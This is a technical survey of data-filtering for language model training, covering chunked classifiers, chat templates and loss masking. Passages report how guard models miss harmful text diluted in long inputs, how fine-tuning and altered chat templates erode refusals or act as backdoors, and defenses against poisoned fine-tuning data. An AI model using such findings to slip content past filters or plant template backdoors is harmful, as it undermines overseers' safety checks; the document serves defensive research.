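O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used chunking in an unusually well-documented safety filter for pretraining data. They wanted to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but still learned ordinary biology. They filtered both the main pretraining data and the annealing data, a smaller, higher-quality set of 50 billion tokens for the last stage of pretraining. The full filter had two stages:

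1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms. It accepted any document that contained fewer than two of them, which cleared 90.64 percent of the annealing documents.
2. ModernBERT-Large, a newer relative of BERT with a window of 8,192 tokens, judged the others. The software split documents that exceeded the window into chunks, and the filter flagged a document if the score of any chunk exceeded 0.0105.

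Suppose a document of 20,000 tokens is split into three chunks with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.02. The filter removes the whole document because of the third chunk, although the average score, about 0.008, is below the threshold.

O'Brien and colleagues set a very low threshold for a score between 0 and 1 because they preferred removing too much to missing something. The two stages together removed 4.96 percent of the annealing documents. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02 percent.

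In their main experiment with this filter, they used it on the annealing data and only the word list on the earlier pretraining data. The model answered 34 percent of questions about the targeted biology correctly, compared with 43 percent for an unfiltered model and 25 percent for guessing. Its general knowledge did not suffer. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject. Even with both stages applied to all the data, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

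These results support the filter as a whole, but they do not show how much chunking contributed, because O'Brien and colleagues did not train a comparison model on data from a filter that read only the first chunk. O'Brien and colleagues did find that ModernBERT outperformed two older models, probably, they thought, because of its longer context window.

The word search checked every document, but fewer than one in ten reached the classifier, the only part of the filter that could assess meaning. In tests, the word list caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch. However, most of these documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. A web page that explained the same material in everyday language could go unflagged by the word search and never reach the classifier.

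### Averages and longer windows

Other pipelines average the scores of a document's chunks instead of letting a single chunk's score determine the result. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes a method for selecting pretraining data with an embedding model that silently drops everything after 2,048 tokens. The method therefore splits longer documents and averages the scores of the chunks. It ignores any chunk of fewer than 50 tokens, so the end of a document can still go unread. This had little effect overall, because more than 95 percent of the documents fit within the limit.

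*DETER* (2026) describes a method for suppressing a chosen subject during pretraining, with medicine as the test case. Its document classifier averages the embeddings of all of a document's chunks, so every token contributes to the result. Training actively works against each selected document, so a wrongly selected one can damage knowledge that the model should keep. The developers therefore had good reason to select only documents that were medical as a whole.

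Averaging the chunk scores can miss a single bad passage. If nine chunks score 0.02 and the tenth scores 0.95, the average is 0.113, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the document. Both rules score every chunk, but only the any-chunk rule, which flags a document when any one chunk exceeds the threshold, catches the passage. Small amounts of a subject are common in web text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that only about 23 percent of documents contained no medical tokens, which is one reason to judge tokens instead of documents.

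A longer window also increases coverage, and needs no rule for combining chunks. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested this while developing HarmFormer, a filter for harmful web pages. They trained the same base model, Longformer, with limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens. With the longer limit, recall (the share of toxic pages that the filter caught) rose from 0.79 to 0.81, and precision (the share of flagged pages that were toxic) rose from 0.86 to 0.88.

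A two-point gain in recall is modest for twice the reading, perhaps because many pages are short or have toxic material near the start. It could still matter at the scale of pretraining. Mendu and colleagues estimated that 4.1 percent of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, were toxic. At that rate, two more points of recall would catch about 820 more toxic pages in every million pages filtered. GPT-4o labeled the pages in this test, and it had missed about a fifth of the toxic pages in a smaller set labeled by experts, so the comparison measures agreement with GPT-4o more than accuracy.

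Guard models can also miss harmful text in very long windows. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models, counting strict and loose settings separately, on harmful texts placed inside harmless passages from Wikipedia. On average, the models caught 76 percent of the harmful texts when the total length was 256 words and 25 percent when it was 32,768 words.

To test whether length alone caused the drop, the researchers also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text. Recall then fell only from 85 to 68 percent, so most of the loss came from dilution, the shrinking share of harmful words in the input. The models also missed harmful text more often in the middle of the input than at either end. Recall at the greatest length varied widely among models and was 69 percent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and 14.5 percent for Llama Guard 3.

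Chunking removed most of the loss. When texts were split into 256-word chunks and flagged if any chunk was flagged, the average F1 score of six guard models on the longest texts rose from 40 to 78. On the shortest texts, it fell from 82.7 to 81.7. So chunking can be worthwhile even if a document fits within the guard model's window.

The improvement may be smaller on ordinary web text. Chen and colleagues removed every passage from their Wikipedia filler that any of a set of guard models flagged as unsafe, so the filler was unlikely to cause false alarms. When they later replaced the filler with real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese text, a version of chunking that adjusts to the input's length still raised the F1 score by 12 to 24 points.

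### How false alarms accumulate

Under an any-chunk rule, every additional chunk is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability p, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags a harmless document of n chunks with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per chunk and ten chunks, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent.

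| Chunks in the document | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

Errors within one document are rarely independent. If one chapter of a medical textbook triggers a false alarm, others probably will too, and several false alarms in one document do no more damage than one. If each of ten chunks has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance that the document is wrongly flagged could be anywhere from 1 percent, if the errors always occur together, to 10 percent, if they never do.

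The rule removes long harmless documents more often than short ones. A dataset could lose many of its books, court decisions and interview transcripts even though nobody judged them unsafe. To bring the false-positive rate for ten-chunk documents back down to 1 percent, a team would need a rate of about 0.1 percent per chunk, and a threshold that strict would miss more harmful chunks. It is often better to send flagged documents to a slower, more accurate filter or to a person. *Deep Ignorance* similarly used its low-compute word search to select documents for the classifier.

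Chunking can also require more computation, because a guard model needs its instructions with every chunk. If the instructions take 500 tokens, the model processes 10,500 tokens to check a 10,000-token document in one piece, but 30,000 to check it in chunks of 250. A plain classifier like ModernBERT has no instructions to repeat.

### Text at the edge of a chunk

When a filter splits a document into chunks, it can separate words that are harmful only together. Suppose a filter removes text that reveals the end of a detective novel. If one chunk ends with "The thief turned out to be" and the next begins with "the gardener", neither chunk reveals the thief on its own. The model may still learn who did it, because the training pipeline may split the document elsewhere.

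Splitting a document can also cause false alarms. If the heading "Common myths about bees" falls in one chunk and the myths in the next, a misinformation filter will treat the myths as the author's own claims. Even without chunking, HarmFormer's false alarms were mostly pages that reported someone else's hateful or violent statements. Splitting such a page can separate a statement from the sentence that attributes it.

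*DataOrchestra* (2026) describes a language model that judges the quality of pretraining text. Its instructions explain that a chunk may start or stop mid-sentence, and tell it not to count this against the text. This is only a partial remedy, because the model must still judge the chunk without the missing words.

Overlapping windows can keep short passages whole when a long document is split. *Progressive Temporal Window Widening* (2016), a study of patterns in data streams, proves that if each window has length 2b and overlaps the next by b, every passage of length b or less appears whole in at least one window. If the text is divided into consecutive blocks of length b, such a passage lies within one block or across two neighboring blocks, and every pair of neighboring blocks forms a window.

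*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) describes a toxicity check on peer reviews of scientific papers. The classifier could read 512 tokens at a time, including two special markers, so the researchers used windows of 510 tokens. They started a new window every 256 tokens and judged each review by its highest-scoring window. Neighboring windows shared 254 tokens, so any passage up to that length was certain to appear whole in at least one window, though a passage of 400 tokens might not.

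Overlapping windows make a filter read some text more than once. HaloGuard, a guard model for live prompts, flags an input if any window is unsafe. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes with windows of 4,096 tokens that start 2,048 tokens apart. It would take three without overlap. For very long documents, windows that overlap by half nearly double the number of passes. They also create more opportunities for false alarms, though fewer than the number of windows suggests, because neighboring windows share half their text.

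Overlap between windows doesn't help if the related passages are farther apart than one window, such as a question at the start of a report and its answer in an appendix. Chen and colleagues first give the guard model the entire text and accept any "unsafe" verdict. If the model doesn't return one and the text is long enough to benefit from chunking, they then check it in chunks.

### Several documents in one training sequence

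Pretraining pipelines commonly join filtered documents into equal blocks, which is called packing. The main pretraining data in *Deep Ignorance* contained about 500 billion tokens in 410 million documents, an average of 1,220 tokens each. O'Brien and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the data filled about 244 million blocks. Because there were fewer blocks than documents, many blocks must have held text from more than one document.

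When a trainer packs its data, its sequence length doesn't limit how much of each document it uses. If a trainer truncates every document at 2,048 tokens, a filter can safely stop there too, provided that both count tokens the same way. A trainer that packs its data instead carries the rest of the document into the next block and eventually uses all of it. A filter that stopped at 2,048 tokens would then read only about 10 percent of a 20,000-token document.

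Packing also puts multiple documents in one block. Unless the pipeline prevents it, the model reads the end of one document as context for the beginning of the next, a combination that the filter never checked. The block also needs a clear mark between documents, usually a control token. The risk is probably small in pretraining, because pipelines normally shuffle their documents and two harmless texts are unlikely to become harmful when placed together.

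A team can filter whole documents before packing them into blocks, or filter the finished blocks. Filtering the blocks means that the filter and the model read the same combinations of text. But many blocks begin in the middle of a sentence, and rejecting one would also discard part of a harmless document while leaving the rest of the harmful one in the next block. Filtering whole documents before packing avoids these problems. If the pipeline also records which document each token came from, engineers can remove every piece of a document that a later check rejects.

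## Chat templates

A chat template joins messages and marks the speakers. It can also add whole sentences to a conversation and leave out text that is in the record.

### How a template renders a conversation

Developers usually write templates in Jinja2. The template for Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba, writes each message as an opening control token, the speaker's role, a line break, the content, a closing control token and another line break. If the conversation doesn't start with a system message, the template first adds one, "You are a helpful assistant." Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a guide to its training library TRL, shows that a record containing only the user message "Hi!" becomes two turns, and most of the text comes from the template.

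Chat templates differ between models. According to Qwen's documentation, its models have had no default system message since Qwen3, so the same file produces different training text for Qwen2 and Qwen3. Even two models built on the same base model can have different templates. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to its general model library, compares two models built on Mistral-7B. One template puts markers around the user's messages and an end token after the assistant's replies only. The other, for Zephyr-7B, labels every speaker and ends every message with a token. These models would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens.

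A template's output also depends on its settings. When a model is in use, software normally adds the opening of an assistant turn to the end of the text, because otherwise the model might continue the user's message instead of answering it. In its guide, Hugging Face recommends turning this off for training. It also warns that if an engineer renders the conversation first and tokenizes it later, the tokenizer may duplicate the template's start and end tokens.

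A fixed sentence that a template adds to every conversation is easy to check because somebody can read it once. Text that a template includes from some records and drops from others is harder to track.

### Three views of the same conversation

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how to prepare a conversation for the guard model Llama Guard 4. In its example, a user asks about the color of an apple and then of the sky, and the assistant answers red and blue. The table compares the contents of these four messages with the guard model's prompt and the training text that Qwen2's template would produce.

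| | Bare message contents | Llama Guard 4's prompt | Qwen2 training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Missing | "User" and "Agent", as ordinary text | "user" and "assistant", after control tokens |
| Ends of messages | Missing | Blank lines | End-of-turn tokens |
| Added text | None | A task, a list of harm categories and an answer format | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Messages that count | All | The last one from the chosen speaker | Those the loss mask selects |

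A filter can check for forbidden words using only the text of each message, but that text doesn't show who is speaking. Suppose one message claims that the earth is flat and the next explains that it is round. The assistant may have corrected the user, or the user may have corrected the assistant. A model trained to imitate the assistant would learn the false claim only in the second case, and a filter that reads only the text can't distinguish the two.

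A filter that reads only the "content" field can also miss part of a reply. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the record may store that reasoning in a separate field. Hugging Face's examples are "reasoning_content" for Qwen and "thinking" for Gemma, Google's family of open models. If the template includes that field, the model trains on reasoning the filter never received.

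Llama Guard's prompt restores the speaker labels, but each call returns a verdict on only one message. The pipeline has to leave out the reply when checking a user's message, and it includes the user's message as context when checking a reply. Checking all four messages about apples and the sky therefore takes four calls, each with one more message than the last, so the guard model processes ten messages in total. If a team sends the whole conversation once and asks about the agent, the verdict covers only the answer "blue".

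Other guard models use different prompts. The sample in NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates*, for example, has the model rate the user's message and the response separately. A team that replaces one guard model with another may therefore have to change the number of calls as well as the wording. It also has to decide where to put system messages, because Llama Guard's prompt has labels only for the user and the agent. The description of Marv, the sarcastic chatbot in OpenAI's example, has no obvious place in that prompt, though it would be part of the training text.

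### A loss setting that changes the text

Qwen3's template drops the reasoning from any reply that comes before the user's last question. TRL has a modified template that keeps the reasoning in every reply and marks which tokens belong to the assistant. Because computing the loss on assistant messages only requires those marks, TRL switches to the modified template automatically when an engineer chooses that setting. For Qwen3, the setting therefore changes the text as well as the loss mask.

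Suppose a record contains two questions. The assistant first reasons that spiders are arachnids and answers that they have eight legs, then reasons that ants are insects and answers that they have six. Qwen3's template leaves out the reasoning about arachnids, but TRL's modified version includes it. If the filter renders the record with the original template and TRL trains with the modified one, the filter approves the record without checking the reasoning about arachnids, and the model still trains on that reasoning.

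This mismatch would make a filter miss training data. It follows from the library's documentation, not from a reported incident. A filter can avoid the mismatch by reading the text that the trainer renders.

TRL also needs its own template because the original can render a tool call differently once the tool's result is added. In an example from Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, a model calls a calculator to multiply 2 by 3. The original template first puts an empty pair of reasoning markers before the call, then omits them once the calculator's answer joins the conversation. TRL calls a template "prefix-preserving" if later messages never change how it renders earlier ones. If a template lacks this property, a filter that checks an agent's conversation as it grows may approve an opening that differs from the one in the finished training example.

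### Templates and safety after fine-tuning

Templates also affect how safely a model behaves after training, even if nobody intends harm. The experiments on this effect measured the trained model's answers and did not test whether a filter had read the training data.

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) first showed that the templates used during and after fine-tuning affect how much of a model's safety training survives. The researchers trained Llama 2-Chat, which normally refuses harmful requests, on grade-school math problems. They then gave it 400 direct harmful requests, had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5, and counted only the answers rated 5. Their plain template contained only the model's usual markers, and their safety template added a system message telling the assistant to be helpful but safe.

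| Template in training | Template in use | Most harmful answers | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Plain | Plain | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Safety | Safety | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Safety | Plain | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain | Safety | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Using the safety message throughout was worse than never using it. Leaving it out of training and adding it afterward worked best, an approach Lyu and colleagues call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". This also worked with GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned with the plain template, where adding the safety message afterward reduced the share of the most harmful answers from 22.8 to 4.5 percent.

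Using different templates for training and testing isn't enough by itself. When Lyu and colleagues trained Llama with the plain template and tested it with another format that had no safety message, the figure rose to 20.5 percent. They suggest that training on harmless examples may make a model comply more readily, and that a familiar template may trigger this tendency, but they say the mechanism is still poorly understood.

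Adding 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses to the training data also helped, reducing the share of the most harmful answers to 2.5 percent even when both templates contained the safety message. The improvement carried over less well to harmful requests written like math problems. The same model failed on 12 percent of these, compared with 4 percent for a model that received the safety message only during use.

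### Distillation with and without a chat template

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the predictions of a larger "teacher". In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the template also matters in distillation. Their students were Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 3 billion parameters that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They trained the students on a standard set of harmless instructions, formatted either with the model's chat template or as plain text without control tokens. The training loss gave equal weight to the reference answers and the teacher's predictions. All the main safety tests used the chat template.

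Before distillation, the Qwen student complied with 17.7 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Afterward it complied with 17.8 percent if it had trained on plain text and 30.8 percent if it had trained with the chat template. The Llama student's rate rose from 12.2 percent to 29.8 percent with plain text and 39.8 percent with the chat template, so plain text did not always prevent an increase. The gap between the two formats was largest for the Gemma student on another test, SORRY-Bench, where compliance rose from 16.0 percent to 19.2 percent with plain text and 51.4 percent with the chat template.

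The students also learned more with the chat template. Qwen's score for following instructions rose from 22.5 to 29.0 with it, but only to 24.0 with plain text. Budathoki and colleagues argue that learning less was not the only reason the plain-text students were safer, because their internal states had also changed less. For each model, they averaged the internal states for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, and took the direction from one average to the other. The cosine similarity between the new direction and the original, where 1 means identical, was 0.97 to 0.99 after plain-text distillation and 0.53 to 0.75 after distillation with the chat template.

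Some of the damage from plain-text training appears only when the model is tested in plain text. On SORRY-Bench without a chat template, the Qwen student trained on plain text complied with 57.7 percent of requests, compared with 54.1 percent for the student trained with the chat template and 44.9 percent for the original model. A safety test in one format can therefore make a model look safer than it is in another.

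The teacher's template mattered as well. When only the teacher or only the student used the chat template, Llama's HarmBench figure stayed between 11 and 14 percent, close to the original 12.2. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage. Their results support the combination of the two templates at least as strongly, because the large increases occurred when teacher and student used the same format. A student may also keep its refusals simply because it learns less from a teacher that reads a different format.

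The researchers removed parts of the template during testing to find out whether one part was responsible. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests each model answered before and after distillation with the chat template.

| Text in the test | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2% → 39.8% | 11.6% → 19.6% | 17.7% → 30.8% |
| Without start and end tokens | 16.4% → 25.8% | 15.7% → 23.4% | 32.4% → 38.4% |
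| Without role markers | 22.3% → 24.8% | 17.8% → 26.0% | 48.8% → 45.8% |
| Request only | 35.7% → 39.8% | 14.5% → 17.0% | 32.1% → 32.8% |

No single part of the template explains the damage in all three model families. Even before distillation, the Qwen model answered nearly half of the harmful requests when role markers were missing, compared with 18 percent with its full template. Its ability to refuse depended heavily on formatting that doesn't appear in the stored messages.

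All the students were small, and the researchers trained them with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Full training could produce larger or smaller effects.

### Repairing a model with the wrong template

Templates also matter when a developer tries to repair a model that has learned from harmful data. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned a useful skill from a dataset that also contained 1,500 harmful examples. The developer wants to restore the models' refusals without losing the skill, but doesn't know which template the attacker used in training.

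The researchers' method, ROPD, uses two fixed teachers. On harmful prompts, the model learns to match the original, safe model. On ordinary tasks, it learns to match the compromised model, which has the skill. The loss for each token is

ℓ = Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v)) + q′ · log(q′ / p′)

where the sum covers the teacher's most likely tokens, q and p are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and q′ and p′ are the probabilities left over for all other tokens. Suppose the sum covers only the word "Sorry", to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 and the student 0.3. The loss is then about 0.79, and it falls to zero when the two agree.

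Guo and colleagues compared ROPD with four earlier defenses. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had learned to write database queries in SQL. They repaired and tested every model with a minimal template. The attacker had used either that template (matched) or the model's native chat template (mismatched). Each cell gives the share of 700 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully, followed by the share of SQL queries it wrote correctly.

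| Defense | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| ROPD | 20.1% / 60.7% | 28.3% / 56.6% |
| SSRD, which corrects internal states | 28.4% / 58.2% | 46.3% / 48.1% |
| RESTA, which adds a "safety vector" to the weights | 21.9% / 58.3% | 53.1% / 3.6% |
| Soft-SFT, which retrains on weighted tokens | 50.1% / 22.0% | 49.9% / 0.0% |
| Rollback, which restores some original weights | 37.7% / 58.7% | 28.9% / 41.1% |

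The mismatch reduced ROPD's safety by about 8 percentage points and its skill only slightly. RESTA lost nearly all of its SQL ability and most of its protection. Rollback produced fewer harmful answers under the mismatch but also fewer correct queries. ROPD's result with matched templates is better than it looks, because even before any attack, the original Llama model answered 18.6 percent of the prompts harmfully in the minimal template, compared with 1.7 percent in its native template.

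Repairing the model in a different template from the attack remained much less effective even with more data. After an attack in the native template, the compromised model answered 62.1 percent of harmful prompts in that template. ROPD with 1,500 examples reduced this to 2.4 percent when the repair also used the native template, but only to 35.6 percent when it used the minimal one. With 6,500 examples, the rates fell to 1.8 and 26.0 percent, respectively.

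Changing the template after a successful repair also brought back some harmful answers. ROPD had repaired a model in the native template, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.4 percent there to 19.7 percent in the minimal template. The researchers see this as evidence that the repair depends on the prompt. But most of the increase is probably unrelated to the repair, since the original model's rate in the minimal template was 18.6 percent. Rollback's rate in the same test was 42.3 percent, which is harder to explain this way.

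The harmful examples in this study were explicit, so a filter that read them might well have caught them before training. Guo and colleagues did not include a filter, and they report only how models behaved after training on the data.

### Checking a template's origin

A chat template is a program with versions, and it may come from the model's developer, a training library such as TRL, or an unaffiliated person online. *Qwen Sharp Chat Templates*, a community project on Hugging Face, had reached version 22.1.1 and archived its earlier versions. Its template follows the user's system prompt with instructions to be brief. If a team trained with it, those instructions would become part of the training text.

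Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that altering a template can change a model's behavior even if its weights stay the same. They also released a tool that compares the template in a downloaded model file with the one in the publisher's original. The tool computes a SHA-256 hash of each template and, if the hashes differ, lists the added and removed lines and calculates how similar the two texts are. It also returns a standard code for "identical", "different" or "error", so an automated pipeline can stop before it loads an unexpected template.

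This comparison requires a trustworthy original and flags every change, even harmless ones. Organizations often customize templates to add their own system prompts or safety rules, and TRL's modified templates would also fail the check. Fogel and colleagues think the method would raise too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. It is easier for a single team, which can review its customized template once and compare later copies with that version. The team should record the hash of the template that the trainer applies, since a library may have replaced the one that came with the model.

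As with downloaded pictures, a matching hash shows only that the template has not changed, not that the filter used it.

Templates can also make a model safer. Fogel and colleagues wrote one that removes role markers from the user's text and labels that text as untrusted. They tested it on seven open models, with 100 malicious and 100 harmless prompts for each. On average, the models refused 61 percent of the malicious prompts without extra protection, 67 percent with a safety-oriented system prompt, 69 percent with the new template and 73 percent with both. Across all four setups, they refused only one of 2,800 harmless prompts.

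The benefit varied by model. Mistral's refusals stayed at 29 percent with the template alone but rose to 46 percent with the template and system prompt together. Llama 3.1 refused 70 percent of prompts with the template alone and 73 percent with the system prompt alone, but 63 percent with both. With 100 prompts per model, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The experiment tested models in use, not the filtering of training data, and the researchers did not fine-tune any model with the protective template. Lyu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about fine-tuning with it, since their safety message protected Llama far better when it was left out of training.

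## Loss masking and the level at which data is judged

After the chat template joins the messages, the loss mask determines which tokens the model learns to predict. A filter that reads only the messages cannot determine which of them the model will learn to imitate. It may also assign a single label to a record of several thousand tokens, although training computes a separate loss for each token.

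### A masked loss worked out

Fine-tuning on conversations usually sets the mask to 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others. The loss is then the average of −log p over the tokens with a mask of 1, where p is the probability the model gave each token.

Suppose a user asks "What do herons eat?" and the assistant answers "They eat fish." In the table, each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the template's control tokens are left out, and the probabilities are invented.

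| Token | Mask | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| do | 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| herons | 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| eat | 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| ? | 0 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| They | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| eat | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| fish | 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| . | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The masked loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 + 0.11) / 4, or 0.60. Without the mask, the average over all nine tokens would be 1.81. The word "herons" would account for more than 40 percent of that average, because nobody can predict which animal a user will ask about.

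If the question is about pandas instead of herons and the answer stays the same, the trained tokens don't change, but the model assigns "fish" a much lower probability. If that probability falls to 0.01, the token's term rises from 1.39 to 4.61 and the loss rises to 1.41. Training then pushes the model toward the false claim that pandas eat fish, even though "pandas" has a mask of 0 and the model never has to predict it. A filter that read only the trained tokens would receive "They eat fish." both times and would have to judge both records the same way.

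Masked words have this influence because a language model predicts each token from its internal states for earlier tokens. When training corrects the prediction of "fish", it also updates the parameters that produced the state for "pandas". The model therefore learns to represent the masked word in whatever way helps it predict the answer.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, measured how much a model can learn from tokens whose loss is masked. They fine-tuned a small model, OLMo 1B, on statements about fictitious authors. In one version, they masked the loss on every occurrence of the authors' names. They then asked the models questions about the authors.

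| Training | Answers that contained an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Loss on all tokens | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |

The untrained model often used the names because it copied them from the questions. The model trained with masked names rarely wrote them but had still learned which facts belonged to which author.

In another experiment, the researchers continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B on four billion tokens, about 5 percent of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They masked the sentences that a classifier rated as possibly or definitely toxic. The resulting model separated toxic from harmless comments better in its internal states than a model trained on the same text without a mask, and its writing was much less toxic.

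Masked text can strongly affect what a model learns, and developers may want it to. For example, a team might deliberately train a model on calm replies to users' insults, with the insults masked. A filter that skipped the insults would ignore text that affects training, but rejecting every record with an insult would discard examples the team wanted. The filter needs to read the masked text and treat it as context that the model isn't trained to write.

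### OpenAI's weight setting

Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service control part of the mask by setting weights of 0 or 1 on assistant messages, as in the record about Marv. Changing these weights can reverse what a record teaches. Suppose the assistant first gives a rude reply and then, after a complaint, a polite one. With weights of 0 and 1, the model learns to answer politely after a complaint, but with weights of 1 and 0, it learns to be rude. A filter that ignores the weights can't tell the two records apart because their text is identical.

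The weight applies to a whole message, so a customer cannot use it to mask one bad sentence in an otherwise good reply. If a filter flags a reply and an engineer sets its weight to 0, the reply stays in the record, and the model still reads it as context for every later message. Deleting the reply would remove that influence but might leave the rest of the conversation making no sense.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how far the Moon is from Earth. The first reply, with a weight of 0, is "384,400 kilometers". The second, with a weight of 1, repeats the number and adds sarcasm. During training, the model has to predict a number that already appears a few lines earlier, so it could learn either the distance to the Moon or just to copy the number.

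### Secret codes in fine-tuning data

In October 2026, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI published *Unmasking the Secret Code*, which reports experiments that separate copying from memorizing. The experiments used canaries, which are artificial records that contain a known secret. Privacy auditors add canaries to training data and later test whether the model reveals the secrets.

In the simplest experiment, the model learned to rewrite rough emails in a formal style. Each canary was an email with a random four-digit code. The code always appeared in the assistant's reply, where the model had to predict it. The researchers varied only the user's message, whose tokens did not count toward the loss. In some runs the message contained the code, and in others the word "redacted" replaced it.

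After training, they gave the model the same email without the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigned to them. If the correct code had rank r among N candidates, its exposure was

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

A code ranked first among 10,000 candidates has an exposure of 13.29, the maximum. One ranked 100th has 6.64, and one ranked 5,000th has 1, so a model that had learned nothing about the codes would have a median exposure of about 1. A high exposure does not guarantee that the model will write the code when asked, so the researchers also checked whether it did.

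When the code was redacted from the message, Qwen3-1.7B had a median exposure of about 4 after each canary had appeared eight times. After 16 appearances, the median reached the maximum, and the model often wrote the code outright. When the code was visible in the message, exposure stayed at chance even after 64 appearances. These models had learned to copy the code from the message, and when it was replaced with a different code, they always wrote the new one. The pattern held across four sizes of Qwen3.

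Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks where fine-tuning made the models more useful. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, learned to sort bank customers' queries, and its accuracy rose from 56 percent to more than 91 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also processes images, learned to find buttons and text fields in screenshots. Its codes were longer, and the researchers ranked each one against 19,999 others, so the highest possible score was 14.29.

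| Model | Code in the input during training | Appearances | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Visible | 64 | below 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Redacted | 16 | 13.29 (maximum) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Visible | 128 | 1.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Redacted | 4 | 14.29 (maximum) |

Models generally memorized disguised codes more than codes they could copy from the input, but less than redacted ones. When the input showed the code in binary, for example, the model could in principle work out the answer from context. Yet after enough repetitions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B memorized codes shown in binary almost as well as redacted ones.

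Auditors can't conclude from these figures that a certain number of repetitions is safe. GPT-OSS-20B's median exposure for canaries that appeared four times was 3.36 when all canaries appeared equally often, and 13.29 when others in the same data appeared more often. Exposure also depended on when the canaries appeared. With a constant learning rate (the size of the training steps), canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if they came early in training and 13.29 if they came late. When the learning rate shrank during training, the late canaries had the lowest exposure.

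The trained text contained the code in every condition, so a filter that checked only the assistant's replies could not have identified which records the model would memorize the code from. To identify those records, a filter would have to compare each reply with its context and look for private information that the context does not supply.

The results also suggest that privacy protection could backfire. If a tool removes account numbers from users' messages but misses them in the assistant's replies, it turns "visible" records into "redacted" ones, and the model may memorize numbers it would otherwise have copied. To avoid this, the tool needs to either remove the numbers from both sides of the conversation or leave them in both.

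Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating low exposure as a guarantee of privacy. Their codes were artificial, and other prompts might recover secrets that their tests did not. The experiments also tested only memorized facts, and harmful habits might not follow the same pattern. If a reply copies a dangerous instruction from the user's message, training on that reply could still teach a model that such instructions are acceptable to repeat.

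### Leaks from the masked part

Every canary had its code in the trained reply, so *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) gives better evidence about text that appears only in the user's message. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned models on about 5,000 math or programming problems with solutions, then asked the models to produce questions on various subjects. They counted how many of the training questions the models reproduced almost word for word.

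For two of the models, the researchers compared training on all tokens with training on the responses only, with the questions masked. The table shows the share of training questions they recovered from models trained on unmanipulated data.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Loss on all tokens | Loss on responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.51% | 1.84% | 1.19% |
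| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.36% | 2.31% | 0.93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 0.34% | 1.19% | 0.61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 0.00% | 1.90% | 0.61% |

Some questions could be recovered even before fine-tuning, presumably because they are common or because the model was trained on similar ones in pretraining. If those are subtracted, masking removed between 50 and 70 percent of the leakage. Masking also reduced leakage when someone had manipulated part of the training data to make the model leak more. In the most affected case, 6.48 percent of questions were recovered with loss on all tokens and 1.70 percent with masking.

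Furukawa and Oprea conclude that masking reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. One likely reason for the remaining leakage is that solutions often restate the problem, so parts of a masked question reappear in the text the model has to predict.

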